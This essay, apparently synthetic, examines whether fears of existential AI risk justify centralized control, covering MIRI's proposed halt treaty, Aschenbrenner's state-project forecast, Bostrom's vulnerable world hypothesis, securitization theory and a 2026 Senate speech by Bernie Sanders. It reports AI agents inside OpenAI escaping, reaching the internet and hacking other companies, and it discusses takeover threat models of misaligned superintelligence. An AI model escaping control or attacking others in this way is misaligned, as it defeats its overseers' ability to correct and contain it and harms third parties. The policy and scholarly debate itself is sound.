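# Emergency framing and the case for centralized plans to manage advanced AI

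## What is the urgency argument, and what is the reply to it?

Advocates of the urgency argument hold that the danger from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is so grave and so near that central planning must replace slower, decentralized decision-making. Critics reply that "existential threat" and "no time" are claims with known political effects, and that powers governments take on such grounds have often outlasted or outgrown their purpose. Critics can make this reply and still think AI is very dangerous.

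Writers on advanced AI mostly use the term for systems far more capable than today's. The most extreme case is superintelligence, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. All four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has warned of extinction from AI for over two decades. Most of the risks they list come from people using AI as a tool, such as for cyberattacks or police surveillance, and they think humanity can probably survive those. They worry more about losing control of AI. Developers build AI systems through automated training, which tunes hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and no one can adjust those numbers by hand to give a system a particular goal. A sufficiently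 capable system with the wrong goals might permanently disempower people. It could then cause human extinction, either to stop people from building rivals to it or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival.

A designed endgame is a plan that settles in advance who will control the arrival of the most advanced AI, and how. Muddling through means that companies, regulators, courts and researchers handle AI in many small, correctable steps, without an overall plan. Scher and colleagues grant that defensive measures and gradual adaptation adequately protect against most technological risks, but they think superintelligence is the exception. The two approaches differ most in how they deal with mistakes. Muddling through works only if people survive their errors and notice them in time, while a designed endgame depends on somebody getting the main choice right at the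 start, or at least building in a good way to revise it.

### The premises

Advocates of the urgency argument seldom number their steps. Put in order, they run like this:

1. The harm is existential: advanced AI could kill everyone, or take the future out of human hands for good.
2. It may come soon, within years or a decade or two.
3. Nobody can correct it afterwards.
4. Dispersed actors, each looking after its own interests, will not prevent it.
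5. Therefore some central authority must take control now.

The claims about gravity, timing and irreversibility are factual, but they concern the future and experts disagree about them. The claim about dispersed actors is also a forecast, but of political behaviour, specifically whether firms and states can restrain themselves when they would lose something by doing so. The conclusion is political and does not follow from these four claims alone. It also requires assuming that a central authority would handle the danger better than dispersed actors would, and that having one is worth whatever freedom and benefits are lost as a result. Advocates often leave these assumptions unstated, and the reply mainly addresses them.

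An example from September 2026 shows that the factual part of the urgency argument can spread without the political part. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by 2030. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, objected that Coxon had not said what anyone should do about it.

The urgency argument does not require certainty about doom. Scher and colleagues rest their case on a one-in-ten chance of extinction. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 10 per cent or more, supposing that someone builds AI able to outperform humans at every task. They also point out that nuclear regulators insist on strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. This is a fair argument for acting, but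 it is less helpful in deciding whether to centralize, which depends on how far a given plan would lower the 10 per cent and what new dangers it would bring. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plan cuts the chance of extinction from 10 per cent to 6 but carries a 3 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. Whether to accept it depends on how one ranks those two outcomes and how much one trusts those estimates.

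### From the urn to the treaty

The most general version of the argument is about technology in general. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom hypothesized that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will make devastation extremely likely unless civilization leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing something gravely illegal, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would wreck civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. He set the threshold for devastation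 below extinction, at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom's leading example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The ingredients are too common to ban, and some people cannot be deterred. Other black balls would give governments, rather than lone killers, an incentive to cause destruction, for instance a weapon that favors whoever strikes first. Bostrom suggested in a note that a race to build superintelligence could be another such case, since a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

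Two remedies would cover most such cases. One is preventive policing good enough to stop almost any individual. Bostrom illustrated it with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, software classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers look into anything suspicious. The scheme would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1 per cent of world output. The other remedy is global governance strong enough to hold states to an agreement even when it conflicts with their vital interests. For the purposes of the hypothesis, a single superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else would also suffice.

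Bostrom comes closest to a "no time" argument when he explains why the world should not wait until the black ball is in sight. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real threat, yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. Treaties and surveillance systems take years to build, and the world might need them much sooner than that after seeing a danger, or even before seeing it.

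Bostrom called the truth of the hypothesis an open question and declined to judge whether stronger surveillance and global governance would be desirable all things considered, though readers sometimes take his paper for a manifesto. He used the phrase "turnkey totalitarianism" for a surveillance system kept on standby. But he also answered those who would therefore build nothing, arguing that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a cruder one that a frightened government throws together in a crisis.

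*Situational Awareness* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, forecast that some form of American state project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in every area) would be under way by 2027 or 2028. It forecast superintelligence by 2030. Aschenbrenner argued that commercial rivalry would push start-ups to race, that their poor security would let China copy their work, and that the head of one company might gain the power to overthrow the government. Regulation would be too slow, on this account, once AI systems began to automate AI research, because the work would then resemble "fighting a war". Aschenbrenner insisted that "my main claim is not normative, but descriptive", but the same chapter describes the state project as the only sane option, which is a normative claim. The period the essay gave for the project's start,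 late 2026 to 2028, has only just begun.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, also expect superintelligence to overwhelm ordinary politics, but they reach nearly the opposite plan. In the central sentence of their 2025 book, quoted in full in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*, they write that if anyone builds it with anything like present methods, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". On that view, a national project to build it would also kill everyone, whoever ran it. The preamble of the draft treaty on the book's website goes directly from the deaths of all people to the need for "urgent, coordinated, and sustained international action". In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the book's online supplement, they argue that any government that understood the danger would want to join, and that the others might have to use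 military force against one that did not, even at the risk of war.

Aschenbrenner and Yudkowsky and Soares all see an emergency, but they disagree about whether anyone could engineer a way to steer a superintelligence after building it. Aschenbrenner thought the problem was hard but manageable with a lead over rivals and a serious chain of command. Yudkowsky and Soares think no one is remotely close to solving it. This disagreement matters for the urgency argument because alarm alone does not determine which plan to adopt, and equally frightened people can want authorities that would conflict with each other.

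### Who would hold the power

Release licensing is the least demanding of the plans. A government gains the power to approve, delay or withdraw advanced AI models, while companies continue to build, own and sell them. One national agency or ministry holds this power, and a legislature can in principle take it back. Both sets of planners consider this inadequate. Aschenbrenner called licensing a "category error" because it applies a tool for products to something more like a weapon. Scher and colleagues object that nobody, including regulators, knows how to make advanced AI pursue human aims. They also want governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards the authorities would have to police its every use. By that reasoning, a licence that takes effect only at release comes too late.

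A single project means that one state or coalition develops the most advanced AI and keeps others from doing so. Aschenbrenner imagined something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, a joint venture of cloud providers, AI companies and government, with a few hundred core researchers at a secure site and trillions of dollars from Congress. Democratic allies would join on terms like those of the wartime Quebec Agreement, under which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb. Other countries would receive peaceful benefits if they gave up their own projects. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure such an effort, notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

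This plan concentrates the most power in the fewest hands, since the American executive would build the technology, decide how to use it and deny it to others. Aschenbrenner relied on ordinary constitutional checks, such as courts and generals who refuse illegal orders. He argued that these have held up for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI companies failed their first test. In a footnote, he noted that Congress and even the Vice President did not know about the original Manhattan Project, and proposed Senate confirmation for the new project's key officials. The essay contains little else about limits, and he conceded that hardly anyone had worked out how the checks and balances would function.

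A halt treaty forbids building AI above some level and enforces the ban. In the most detailed example, by Scher and colleagues, no one could train a new model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and any training run above 10^22 would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is low enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about four times as much computation, though people could keep using existing models. Owners of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to move them into monitored facilities. This helps enforce the training limit, because 16 such chips running at full capacity would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations.

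Better algorithms would invalidate this calculation. The drafters use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, fewer than two chips could do the work of 16 after two years. The drafters would therefore also ban research into better general training methods and have governments interview and track the people able to do it. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 research staff. They say they dislike restricting research but see no way to avoid it.

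An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run all this by consensus. A technical body under a Director-General would do the daily work. Where delay poses a security risk, the Director-General could change the thresholds at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Other states could join, attend a review every three years and suggest amendments, which the Council would not have to adopt. The agreement has no end date. A state could leave on a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it would remain exposed to "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI facilities. Except in emergencies, sanctions and other pressure would have to be tried first, and the Council would review each Protective Action afterwards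 for necessity and proportion. David Abecassis, one of the drafters, describes the arrangement as a "defensive military coalition".

A halt treaty of this kind confers a power to forbid and, unlike the single project, leaves nobody in possession of a superintelligence. But its reach is wider than that of either other plan, because two governments would set rules for the whole world and could authorize force against countries that never signed. Under the consensus rule, either power can block a new restriction, but either can also block the removal of one already in place. The drafters count the difficulty of removal as a strength, since it protects the ban from short-term pressure to relax it.

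They do not expect governments to adopt the full text soon. The annotated *Tentative Draft of a Treaty* on the book's website describes its numerical limits as guesses and allows that states may prefer smaller first steps. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), which restates the later agreement in plain language, sketches such steps: a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then secure channels between officials and advance notice of major training runs, and only later binding limits. The *Summary* says political will is often missing "right up until it suddenly isn't", and lists an alarming crisis or near miss first among the things that might create it. Aschenbrenner drew the same lesson from March 2020, when the United States went from complacency about Covid to shutdown within weeks. Both plans therefore count on being adopted in a moment of fear, which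 is the kind of moment that concerns the critics.

### The planners' case in 2026

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien recount how AI agents inside OpenAI broke loose in May, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July, while the public learned the full extent only in August. This is better evidence than the planners had when the book came out that developers can lose track of their own systems, but it bears less directly on whether such failures will be beyond repair. A defender of muddling through could describe the same events as an error that people survived, discovered late and investigated. MIRI has an answer to this. It argues in a recent memo that AI agents will likely soon be self-sufficient and able to operate outside human control, so that no company or government could simply shut them down.

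The institute's recent posts also cite calls by heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown of the industry, along with a collection of Chinese statements in favour of international governance. These support the case for a halt treaty by making agreement look less unrealistic. They are in tension with the premise that dispersed actors will not act, although a planner can fairly reply that people who call for a joint slowdown are admitting they will not stop alone.

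Other advocates argued throughout the year that time was short. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, urged governments to ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot. A day later, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, responded to speeches by world leaders at the United Nations. In his *Statement* (2026), Aguirre welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency required practical solutions. Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, think people cannot prevent superintelligence altogether and want to delay it to 2040 so that the world has time to prepare, as Axios reported in *First look* (2026). Their plan is still a designed endgame, but its fourteen-year horizon leaves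 more room for argument than a demand for prohibition this year.

### The weak and the strong reply

The weak form of the reply is that claims of urgency need scrutiny and limits. Anyone who asks for exceptional power over AI should have to show why ordinary means would fail, and any power granted should have a defined purpose, outside review and a way to end. This is compatible with all three kinds of plan. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), an early response to Bostrom's idea, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom feared, and warned about the downsides of relying too heavily on governance. Some planners accept much of the weak form themselves. Rufo Guerreschi, who campaigns for an AI treaty modelled on the 1946 Baruch Plan for atomic energy, thinks a treaty would be good only if it also reduced the global concentration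 of power and wealth. He understands why many would rather gamble on superintelligence than accept an authoritarian treaty. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates some pathways to authoritarian abuse, and suggest shared control, narrow mandates and transparency as safeguards.

The strong form of the urgency argument holds that emergency framing is itself a reason to reject centralization, because talk of survival and lost time has political effects whether or not it is true. If survival is at stake, no harm from the remedy can outweigh it, and if there is no time, hearings, trials and opposition seem dispensable, even though they are how a society finds out that its leaders are wrong. The argument draws on the history of emergency powers and on securitization theory, the study of how issues come to count as existential threats that justify breaking normal rules.

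No single author has assembled the strong form of the reply for AI. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes part of this reply. The post uses securitization theory to argue that Aschenbrenner frames AI as above all a matter of national security, and that narratives of this type have been among the most dangerous in the past. But it also faults him for not properly considering a pause and for being too pessimistic about international cooperation. Its objection is to one emergency story and the single project that story supports, and it doesn't rule out a treaty to halt AI development.

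The strong form runs into difficulty because true and false alarms are worded the same way. If emergency framing counted against central control whatever the facts, it would do so even when all four premises were true. A defender therefore also has to argue that requests for central control in past emergencies were unreliable often enough to justify a presumption against them, or that concentrated power over AI is a danger on the same scale as the one it is supposed to prevent.

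The planners dispute this last point. Scher and colleagues argue that, on the present course, a private company will probably build superintelligence, and perhaps one to ten people would control it with minimal public oversight. Aschenbrenner similarly fears that a company head could have the power to stage a coup. If they are right, power will be concentrated even without a central plan, in the hands of whoever wins the race. So the strong form needs reasons, beyond distrust of emergencies, to think that muddling through can restrain companies as well as governments.

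This debate is separate from the one over whether AI will kill everyone. Sceptics such as Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, and Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, dispute Yudkowsky and Soares's factual premises. Neither form of the reply requires disputing those premises. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in three can hold even the strong form if she also believes that a frightened government with a monopoly on the technology would raise that chance.

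## What happens when an issue is declared an existential threat?

Critics who warn about the political effects of emergency talk draw mainly on the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars at a peace research institute in Copenhagen as the Cold War ended. Security scholars were then debating whether their field should cover only armies and wars or also poverty, migration and the environment. Ole Wæver, a member of the group, thought both sides had overlooked what a leader does by calling something a matter of security. His *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) argues that the leader moves the issue into a special area and claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary" against it.

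Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed this idea into a full theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They sorted public issues by how governments treat them. Governments leave non-political issues alone and handle political ones through debate, budgets and law. An issue is securitized once people accept it as an existential threat that justifies measures outside those procedures. An issue's category does not depend only on how much harm it does. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction to the theory, points out that traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do. Societies accept the accidents, yet since September 2001 governments have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and continued warfare.

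### From a claim to exceptional measures

The process starts when a person or group, called the securitizing actor, declares that something faces an existential threat. The actor is usually a minister or another member of a political or military elite, but Baele and Thomson note in *Securitization Theory* that lobbyists and pressure groups can also be securitizing actors.

The actor has to present the danger as existential. For Wæver, a security problem is one that can undercut the political order and so "alter the premises for all other questions". A recession may be terrible, but it leaves a government in place to deal with the next problem, while conquest may not. If survival is at stake, the issue comes before every other, because failure to deal with it would make the others irrelevant.

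The referent object is what the actor says is in danger, and it needs a recognized claim to survival. In 1995 Wæver insisted that the concept of security refers to the state, because only state security had an established tradition behind it. He feared that security would otherwise come to mean everything politically desirable. The 1998 book also allowed nations, religious communities, economies and even single species as referent objects. Later work extended the theory to all of humanity under the name macrosecuritization.

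Declaring an issue an existential threat is a securitizing move. It becomes securitization only when an audience accepts it, whether that is the public, a parliament or a circle of officials. Exceptional measures can then follow, such as secrecy, detention without trial or limits on speech.

How far the process has to go is less clear than this sequence suggests. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde required only that the claim gain enough resonance to make emergency measures possible to justify, not that anyone adopt them. A later definition by Buzan and Wæver, which Stritzel (2007) quotes, similarly requires the shared understanding to "enable a call for urgent and exceptional measures". On this looser test, a society could have securitized an issue before its government had done anything about it.

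### Security as a speech act

Wæver took the idea of a speech act from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who observed that people use some sentences to do things, not just to describe them. Someone who says "I do" at a wedding gets married by saying it. Austin distinguished what a speaker says, what the speaker does in saying it, and how it affects listeners. If an official announces that the river will reach the town tonight, the content is a forecast, the act is a warning, and the effect may be that people leave.

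In Wæver's account, a leader who calls something a threat to national survival is also claiming authority, though the statement sounds purely descriptive. Listeners who accept the description tend to accept the claim too. This part of the theory matters most for the reply to the urgency argument, because it suggests why people move so easily from a factual premise about danger to a political conclusion about who should be in charge.

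Such claims can fail, and the 1998 book gives three conditions that help them succeed. First, the claim should follow a recognizable plot, with an existential threat, a point of no return and a possible way out. Second, the speaker should have enough standing for the audience to listen. Third, the speaker should be able to point to things that people already associate with danger, such as tanks or polluted water. The urgency argument about AI closely fits the plot in the first condition, with a treaty or a state project as the way out, though the book is not about AI.

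### Why Wæver prefers ordinary politics

Wæver rejected the common assumption that more security is always better. He argued that the idea of security still carries the logic of war, even when no soldiers are involved. He drew on the Prussian war theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who held that entering a war is a political decision, but that a state must then follow war's own rules or lose. Each side is then pushed to use everything it has. Applied to pollution or migration, this logic favours threat and defence over bargaining, and it gives the state the leading role whether or not the state is good at solving the problem.

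Wæver also distrusted the people who declare an issue an existential threat. Since elites decide what counts as a security problem, "power holders can always try to use the instrument of securitization" to gain control of an issue. He compared pressing unwanted change on a ruling elite to playing against an opponent who can change the rules at any time, and he saw no easy way to prevent this abuse.

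For these reasons the Copenhagen School regarded security as a failure of normal politics and generally preferred desecuritization, which Baele and Thomson, quoting the 1998 book, describe as moving issues "out of emergency mode" and back into ordinary bargaining. Wæver saw the East–West détente of the 1970s partly as desecuritization. Western governments reassured the communist regimes, which then had less reason to treat every contact with the West as a threat to their survival. The 1998 book accepts, however, that a state facing an implacable aggressor may have no alternative to securitization.

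The theory's picture of emergency owes much to Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi Party. Schmitt opened *Political Theology* (1922) by defining the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, the moment when the normal legal order no longer applies. He argued that no constitution can list in advance what an extreme emergency will look like or require, so someone must decide whether one exists and what to do about it. In his view, the law cannot fully bind that decision. Wæver's speech act is similar in that a person with authority declares an emergency, which the facts alone do not establish, and claims freedom from the usual rules.

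The Copenhagen School departed from Schmitt in two ways. It held that the audience can reject a claim of emergency, and it regretted the suspension of ordinary politics, which Schmitt thought revealed who really held authority. Critical Legal Thinking calls the theory an "inverted and critical take" on Schmitt's doctrine. The difference matters for AI because the weak form of the reply, that any new power should have limits, makes sense only if Schmitt was wrong to think that law cannot bind an emergency decision.

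### Audiences, offices and risks

Later scholars found the original account too simple, especially about the audience's role. If saying the word "security" is itself the act, it is unclear why anyone else has to agree, since needing their agreement would mean that speech alone is not enough. In *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, McDonald objected that the theory is limited to the speech of dominant actors, the moment they intervene, and the naming of threats.

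In 2005, Thierry Balzacq offered the best-known correction, treating securitization as persuasion whose success depends on the audience's experience and interests, the circumstances, and the relative power of speaker and listeners. The public would have received the same warning about aircraft security differently before and after the September 11 attacks. *‘Securitization’ revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) adds that one claim may face several audiences, and that analysts should identify the "enabling audience", whose consent empowers someone to act. It distinguishes moral support from a formal mandate such as a vote. In 2003, Tony Blair failed to persuade the British public to support invading Iraq but obtained Parliament's agreement, and Britain went to war.

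Scholars of the Paris School, among them Didier Bigo, shifted attention from speeches to routine work. They argue that police forces, border agencies and database managers make something into a security matter through what they do every day, often without any dramatic declaration. Baele and Thomson give the examples of border fences, new specialist institutions and the linking of security databases with other records. A migrant whose fingerprints go into a police system becomes a security case even if no minister has ever called migration a threat. Applying this approach to AI would mean watching who sets up a testing office, who gets access to its results and which other agencies may use them, most of which a critic would miss by studying only speeches.

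In a 2012 article on climate politics, Olaf Corry questioned whether security language always leads to emergency measures. He distinguished threats, which cause harm directly, from risks, which are conditions that make harm possible. A threat such as an invading army calls for defence, which means keeping it out or destroying it. Building on a flood plain is a risk, and it calls for lasting management through precaution, monitoring and reduced vulnerability. Governments that treat a problem as a risk may do a great deal about it without suspending any rules.

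Risk management can still harm liberty. It may continue for as long as the risk exists, whereas a defence can end when the enemy surrenders or goes home. The detailed halt treaty by Scher and colleagues combines the two. Its strikes on forbidden AI facilities defend against a threat, while its permanent caps on training and its tracking of researchers manage a risk.

### Senator Sanders declares an emergency

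On December 2, 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, told the Senate that AI is "a national emergency and demands immediate and bold action from Congress". The speech contains nearly every element of the theory.

Sanders was the securitizing actor. As a veteran senator with a national following, he has considerable standing, but not on machine learning. He admitted to being "not an expert" and relied on the authority of others. According to Curi (2026), *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, his prepared remarks cited the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio on the risk of extinction, as well as AI industry leaders' warnings about loss of control.

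The existential threat was that AI might escape human control, and the referent object was "the very existence of humanity", a phrase quoted in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). Sanders also spoke of danger to the economy, jobs, privacy, democracy and children's emotional well-being. Most of these would not meet Wæver's test. Mass unemployment, for example, would be a disaster, but Congress would still exist and could respond to it. Listing such harms next to extinction probably widened the speech's appeal, but it also lends the urgency of the gravest danger to all the others, which is the kind of stretching Wæver complained about.

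Sanders pointed to outages that had disrupted banks, air travel and an internal communications system of the National Security Agency a few weeks earlier. He suggested that they might be the beginning of "catastrophic breakdowns"; the administration replied that they were not major coordinated cyberattacks. When he announced his bill in September, he had also cited the escape of OpenAI's agents, which the company took nearly two weeks to discover, according to his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

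Senator Sanders's proposed response was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, written with Representative Greg Casar of Texas. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal regulator has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The regulator would be a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, ABC News reported in *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). It would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban through agreements, alliances and export controls.

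How much a ban on superintelligence would cover depends on how the term is defined. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is close to the definition Scher and colleagues use. But it also includes any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so, which is a far lower threshold. The summary does not specify which humans or how many tasks, so a strict regulator might apply the definition to models already on sale. A ban that its sponsors justify by the danger of extinction could thus cover products that nobody thinks pose that danger.

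Yet the bill is hardly an exceptional measure in the theory's sense. Sanders used emergency language largely to get Congress to start the ordinary process of passing a law, with committees and votes, and he did not ask anyone to bypass the law. He drew his comparisons from everyday regulation, saying the authorities would investigate a maker of dangerous toys and close a restaurant that poisoned its customers. He acknowledged that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry", which is the language of precaution. In Corry's terms, the ban treats superintelligence as a threat to keep out, while the pause and the regulator treat other advanced AI as a risk to manage.

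### Who accepted it?

The speech was a securitizing move, but it did not achieve securitization by any test that requires the consent of those with power to act. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, points out that only the president can formally declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act. No vote followed the speech, and the bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September.

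The bill's prospects improve somewhat in January. Democrats won both chambers in November's midterm elections, and Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress. He is also due to chair the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, which will let him hold hearings. A different committee has handled the bill so far, however. Donald Trump, who could veto it, has resisted slowing AI for fear that China would gain an advantage.

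The public is the audience most open to Sanders's description of the danger. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September survey by the Quinnipiac University Poll, found that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In a Politico poll that Giella cites, about two in three respondents saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

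However, voters who believe AI could end humanity may not treat it as a priority. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 per cent named AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all those surveyed thought extinction was likely or possible but did not put AI in their top two. The interviews took place in late May and early June, before the news about OpenAI's agents, so the gap may have narrowed since.

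Fewer people support stopping AI development than accept that AI is dangerous, at least when pollsters offer a milder option. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30 per cent of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Far more Quinnipiac respondents, 86 per cent, supported independent safety standards even if they delay progress. Such standards are ordinary regulation, which people can support without accepting that there is an emergency.

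Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported a better result for Sanders, a survey in which two-thirds of voters supported his bill. But the report appeared on September 10, about two weeks before he and Casar introduced it, so respondents were judging a proposal rather than the bill's text. Yes-or-no questions about a single bill also tend to draw more support than the same idea would get as one of several options.

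A further difficulty for central control is that Americans want someone to control AI but do not seem to trust the people who would probably do it. About eight in ten adults told the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization, that it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and that few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that more people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52 per cent) than about autonomous agents doing so (33 per cent).

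The public side of securitization may be well under way by the looser Copenhagen test, which requires only enough resonance to make emergency measures arguable. It has not begun, at least with this speech, by the stricter test of an enabling audience. Sanders has a good deal of moral support but no mandate, roughly the reverse of Blair's position in 2003.

### The climate precedent

An emergency declaration can also win formal approval and still change very little. In May 2019 the British House of Commons approved an opposition motion declaring an environment and climate emergency, but the motion gave ministers no new powers. Canada's House of Commons passed a similar motion that June, and the next day the government approved the expansion of the Trans Mountain oil pipeline. More than two thousand local and national bodies have made such declarations, but they have seldom suspended any rule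 as a result. Campaigners urged President Joe Biden to declare a national climate emergency, which could have allowed him to restrict crude oil exports, but he never formally did.

Corry's distinction helps explain this. Governments have mostly treated climate change as a risk to be managed over decades through targets, subsidies and adaptation. The harm comes from billions of ordinary activities, many of them the voters' own, so a government has no single source to seize or shut down. Also, many of the bodies that declared emergencies were town councils with few powers.

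If talk of existential threat by itself led to concentrated power, thousands of climate emergency declarations should have produced more of it. Supporters of urgent action on AI can't take much comfort from this, since their warnings could also be applauded but not acted on. But AI differs from carbon in a way that makes drastic measures easier. A handful of companies train the most advanced models in very large data centres, so a government could stop much of the activity with a few orders. A declared AI emergency might therefore change more than the climate declarations did.

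### What the theory cannot settle

Wæver deliberately set aside whether threats are real and studied the act of declaring them. In his analysis, security is "not of interest as a sign that refers to something more real." George W. Bush persuaded most Americans in 2003 that Saddam Hussein had stocks of weapons of mass destruction, and Winston Churchill told the British in 1940 that Germany threatened their survival as a nation. A securitization theorist could describe both cases in the same terms, because each leader named a threat to a referent object (the thing to be protected) and asked an audience for extraordinary effort. It took evidence from outside the theory to show that Bush was wrong about the weapons and Churchill was right about Germany.

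Showing that Sanders, or Yudkowsky and Soares, are securitizing AI therefore does not refute the urgency argument. Balzacq similarly conceded that some threats can wreck whole political communities regardless of what anyone says about them. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be such a threat.

The description of securitization also does not establish that it is bad. Wæver prefers ordinary politics because he judges that emergency treatment usually does more harm than good, and one can reject that judgement in a particular case. Some scholars of climate politics do, arguing that the climate crisis is dire enough to make securitization the right way to mobilize resources. Rita Floyd has proposed moral criteria for when emergency treatment is permissible. Keeping an issue in ordinary politics can also lead to deaths if ordinary politics is too slow.

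The theory applies more directly to the claim that a danger justifies special authority. Someone who accepts every factual premise of the urgency argument can still ask why a particular senator, president or council should gain a special right to act, whose consent is needed, and who will decide that the emergency is over. Wæver's essay gives reasons to expect that people who hold such a right will be slow to give it up, but it offers few cases in which anyone tested that expectation.

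## Does calling AI a threat to humanity bring cooperation or rivalry?

Supporters of a halt treaty need American voters and leaders in Washington and Beijing to accept that AI endangers everyone. A danger to all of humanity gives rivals a shared reason to act. But scientists and diplomats have given similar warnings about nuclear weapons, germ warfare and the climate since the 1940s, and rival states have often kept competing.

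### Why states hold up better than humanity

Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, used the term macrosecuritization for security claims made at a level above the state. One such claim can organize many smaller ones. During the Cold War, for example, a government could treat a labor strike at home as part of a worldwide struggle against communism, and ask an ally for weapons on that basis. The thing said to be under threat, called the referent object, need not be all of humanity. In the Cold War it was usually the free world or socialism.

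According to Buzan and Wæver, the Copenhagen School had expected most security politics to happen at the level of states and similar groups because such groups can easily present one another as threats, while someone who speaks for the whole world has trouble finding an audience. There is no world parliament or electorate to authorize action. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) suggest in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that states also have clearer enemies than humanity does, which strengthens their members' sense of belonging. AI might be a partial exception, because a machine with its own goals could be seen as an enemy in a way that carbon dioxide cannot. But a government that fears such a machine may still fear a rival's machine more than its own.

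### Sears's comparison

In his doctoral dissertation, the political scientist Nathan Sears compared ten attempts to treat something as a threat to humanity, ranging from atomic energy to biodiversity loss. He studied three closely: the international control of atomic energy (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and AI since 2014. In each case he found that a story in which a technology endangers humanity and states must restrain themselves together competed with one in which a rival endangers the nation and the nation must be strong.

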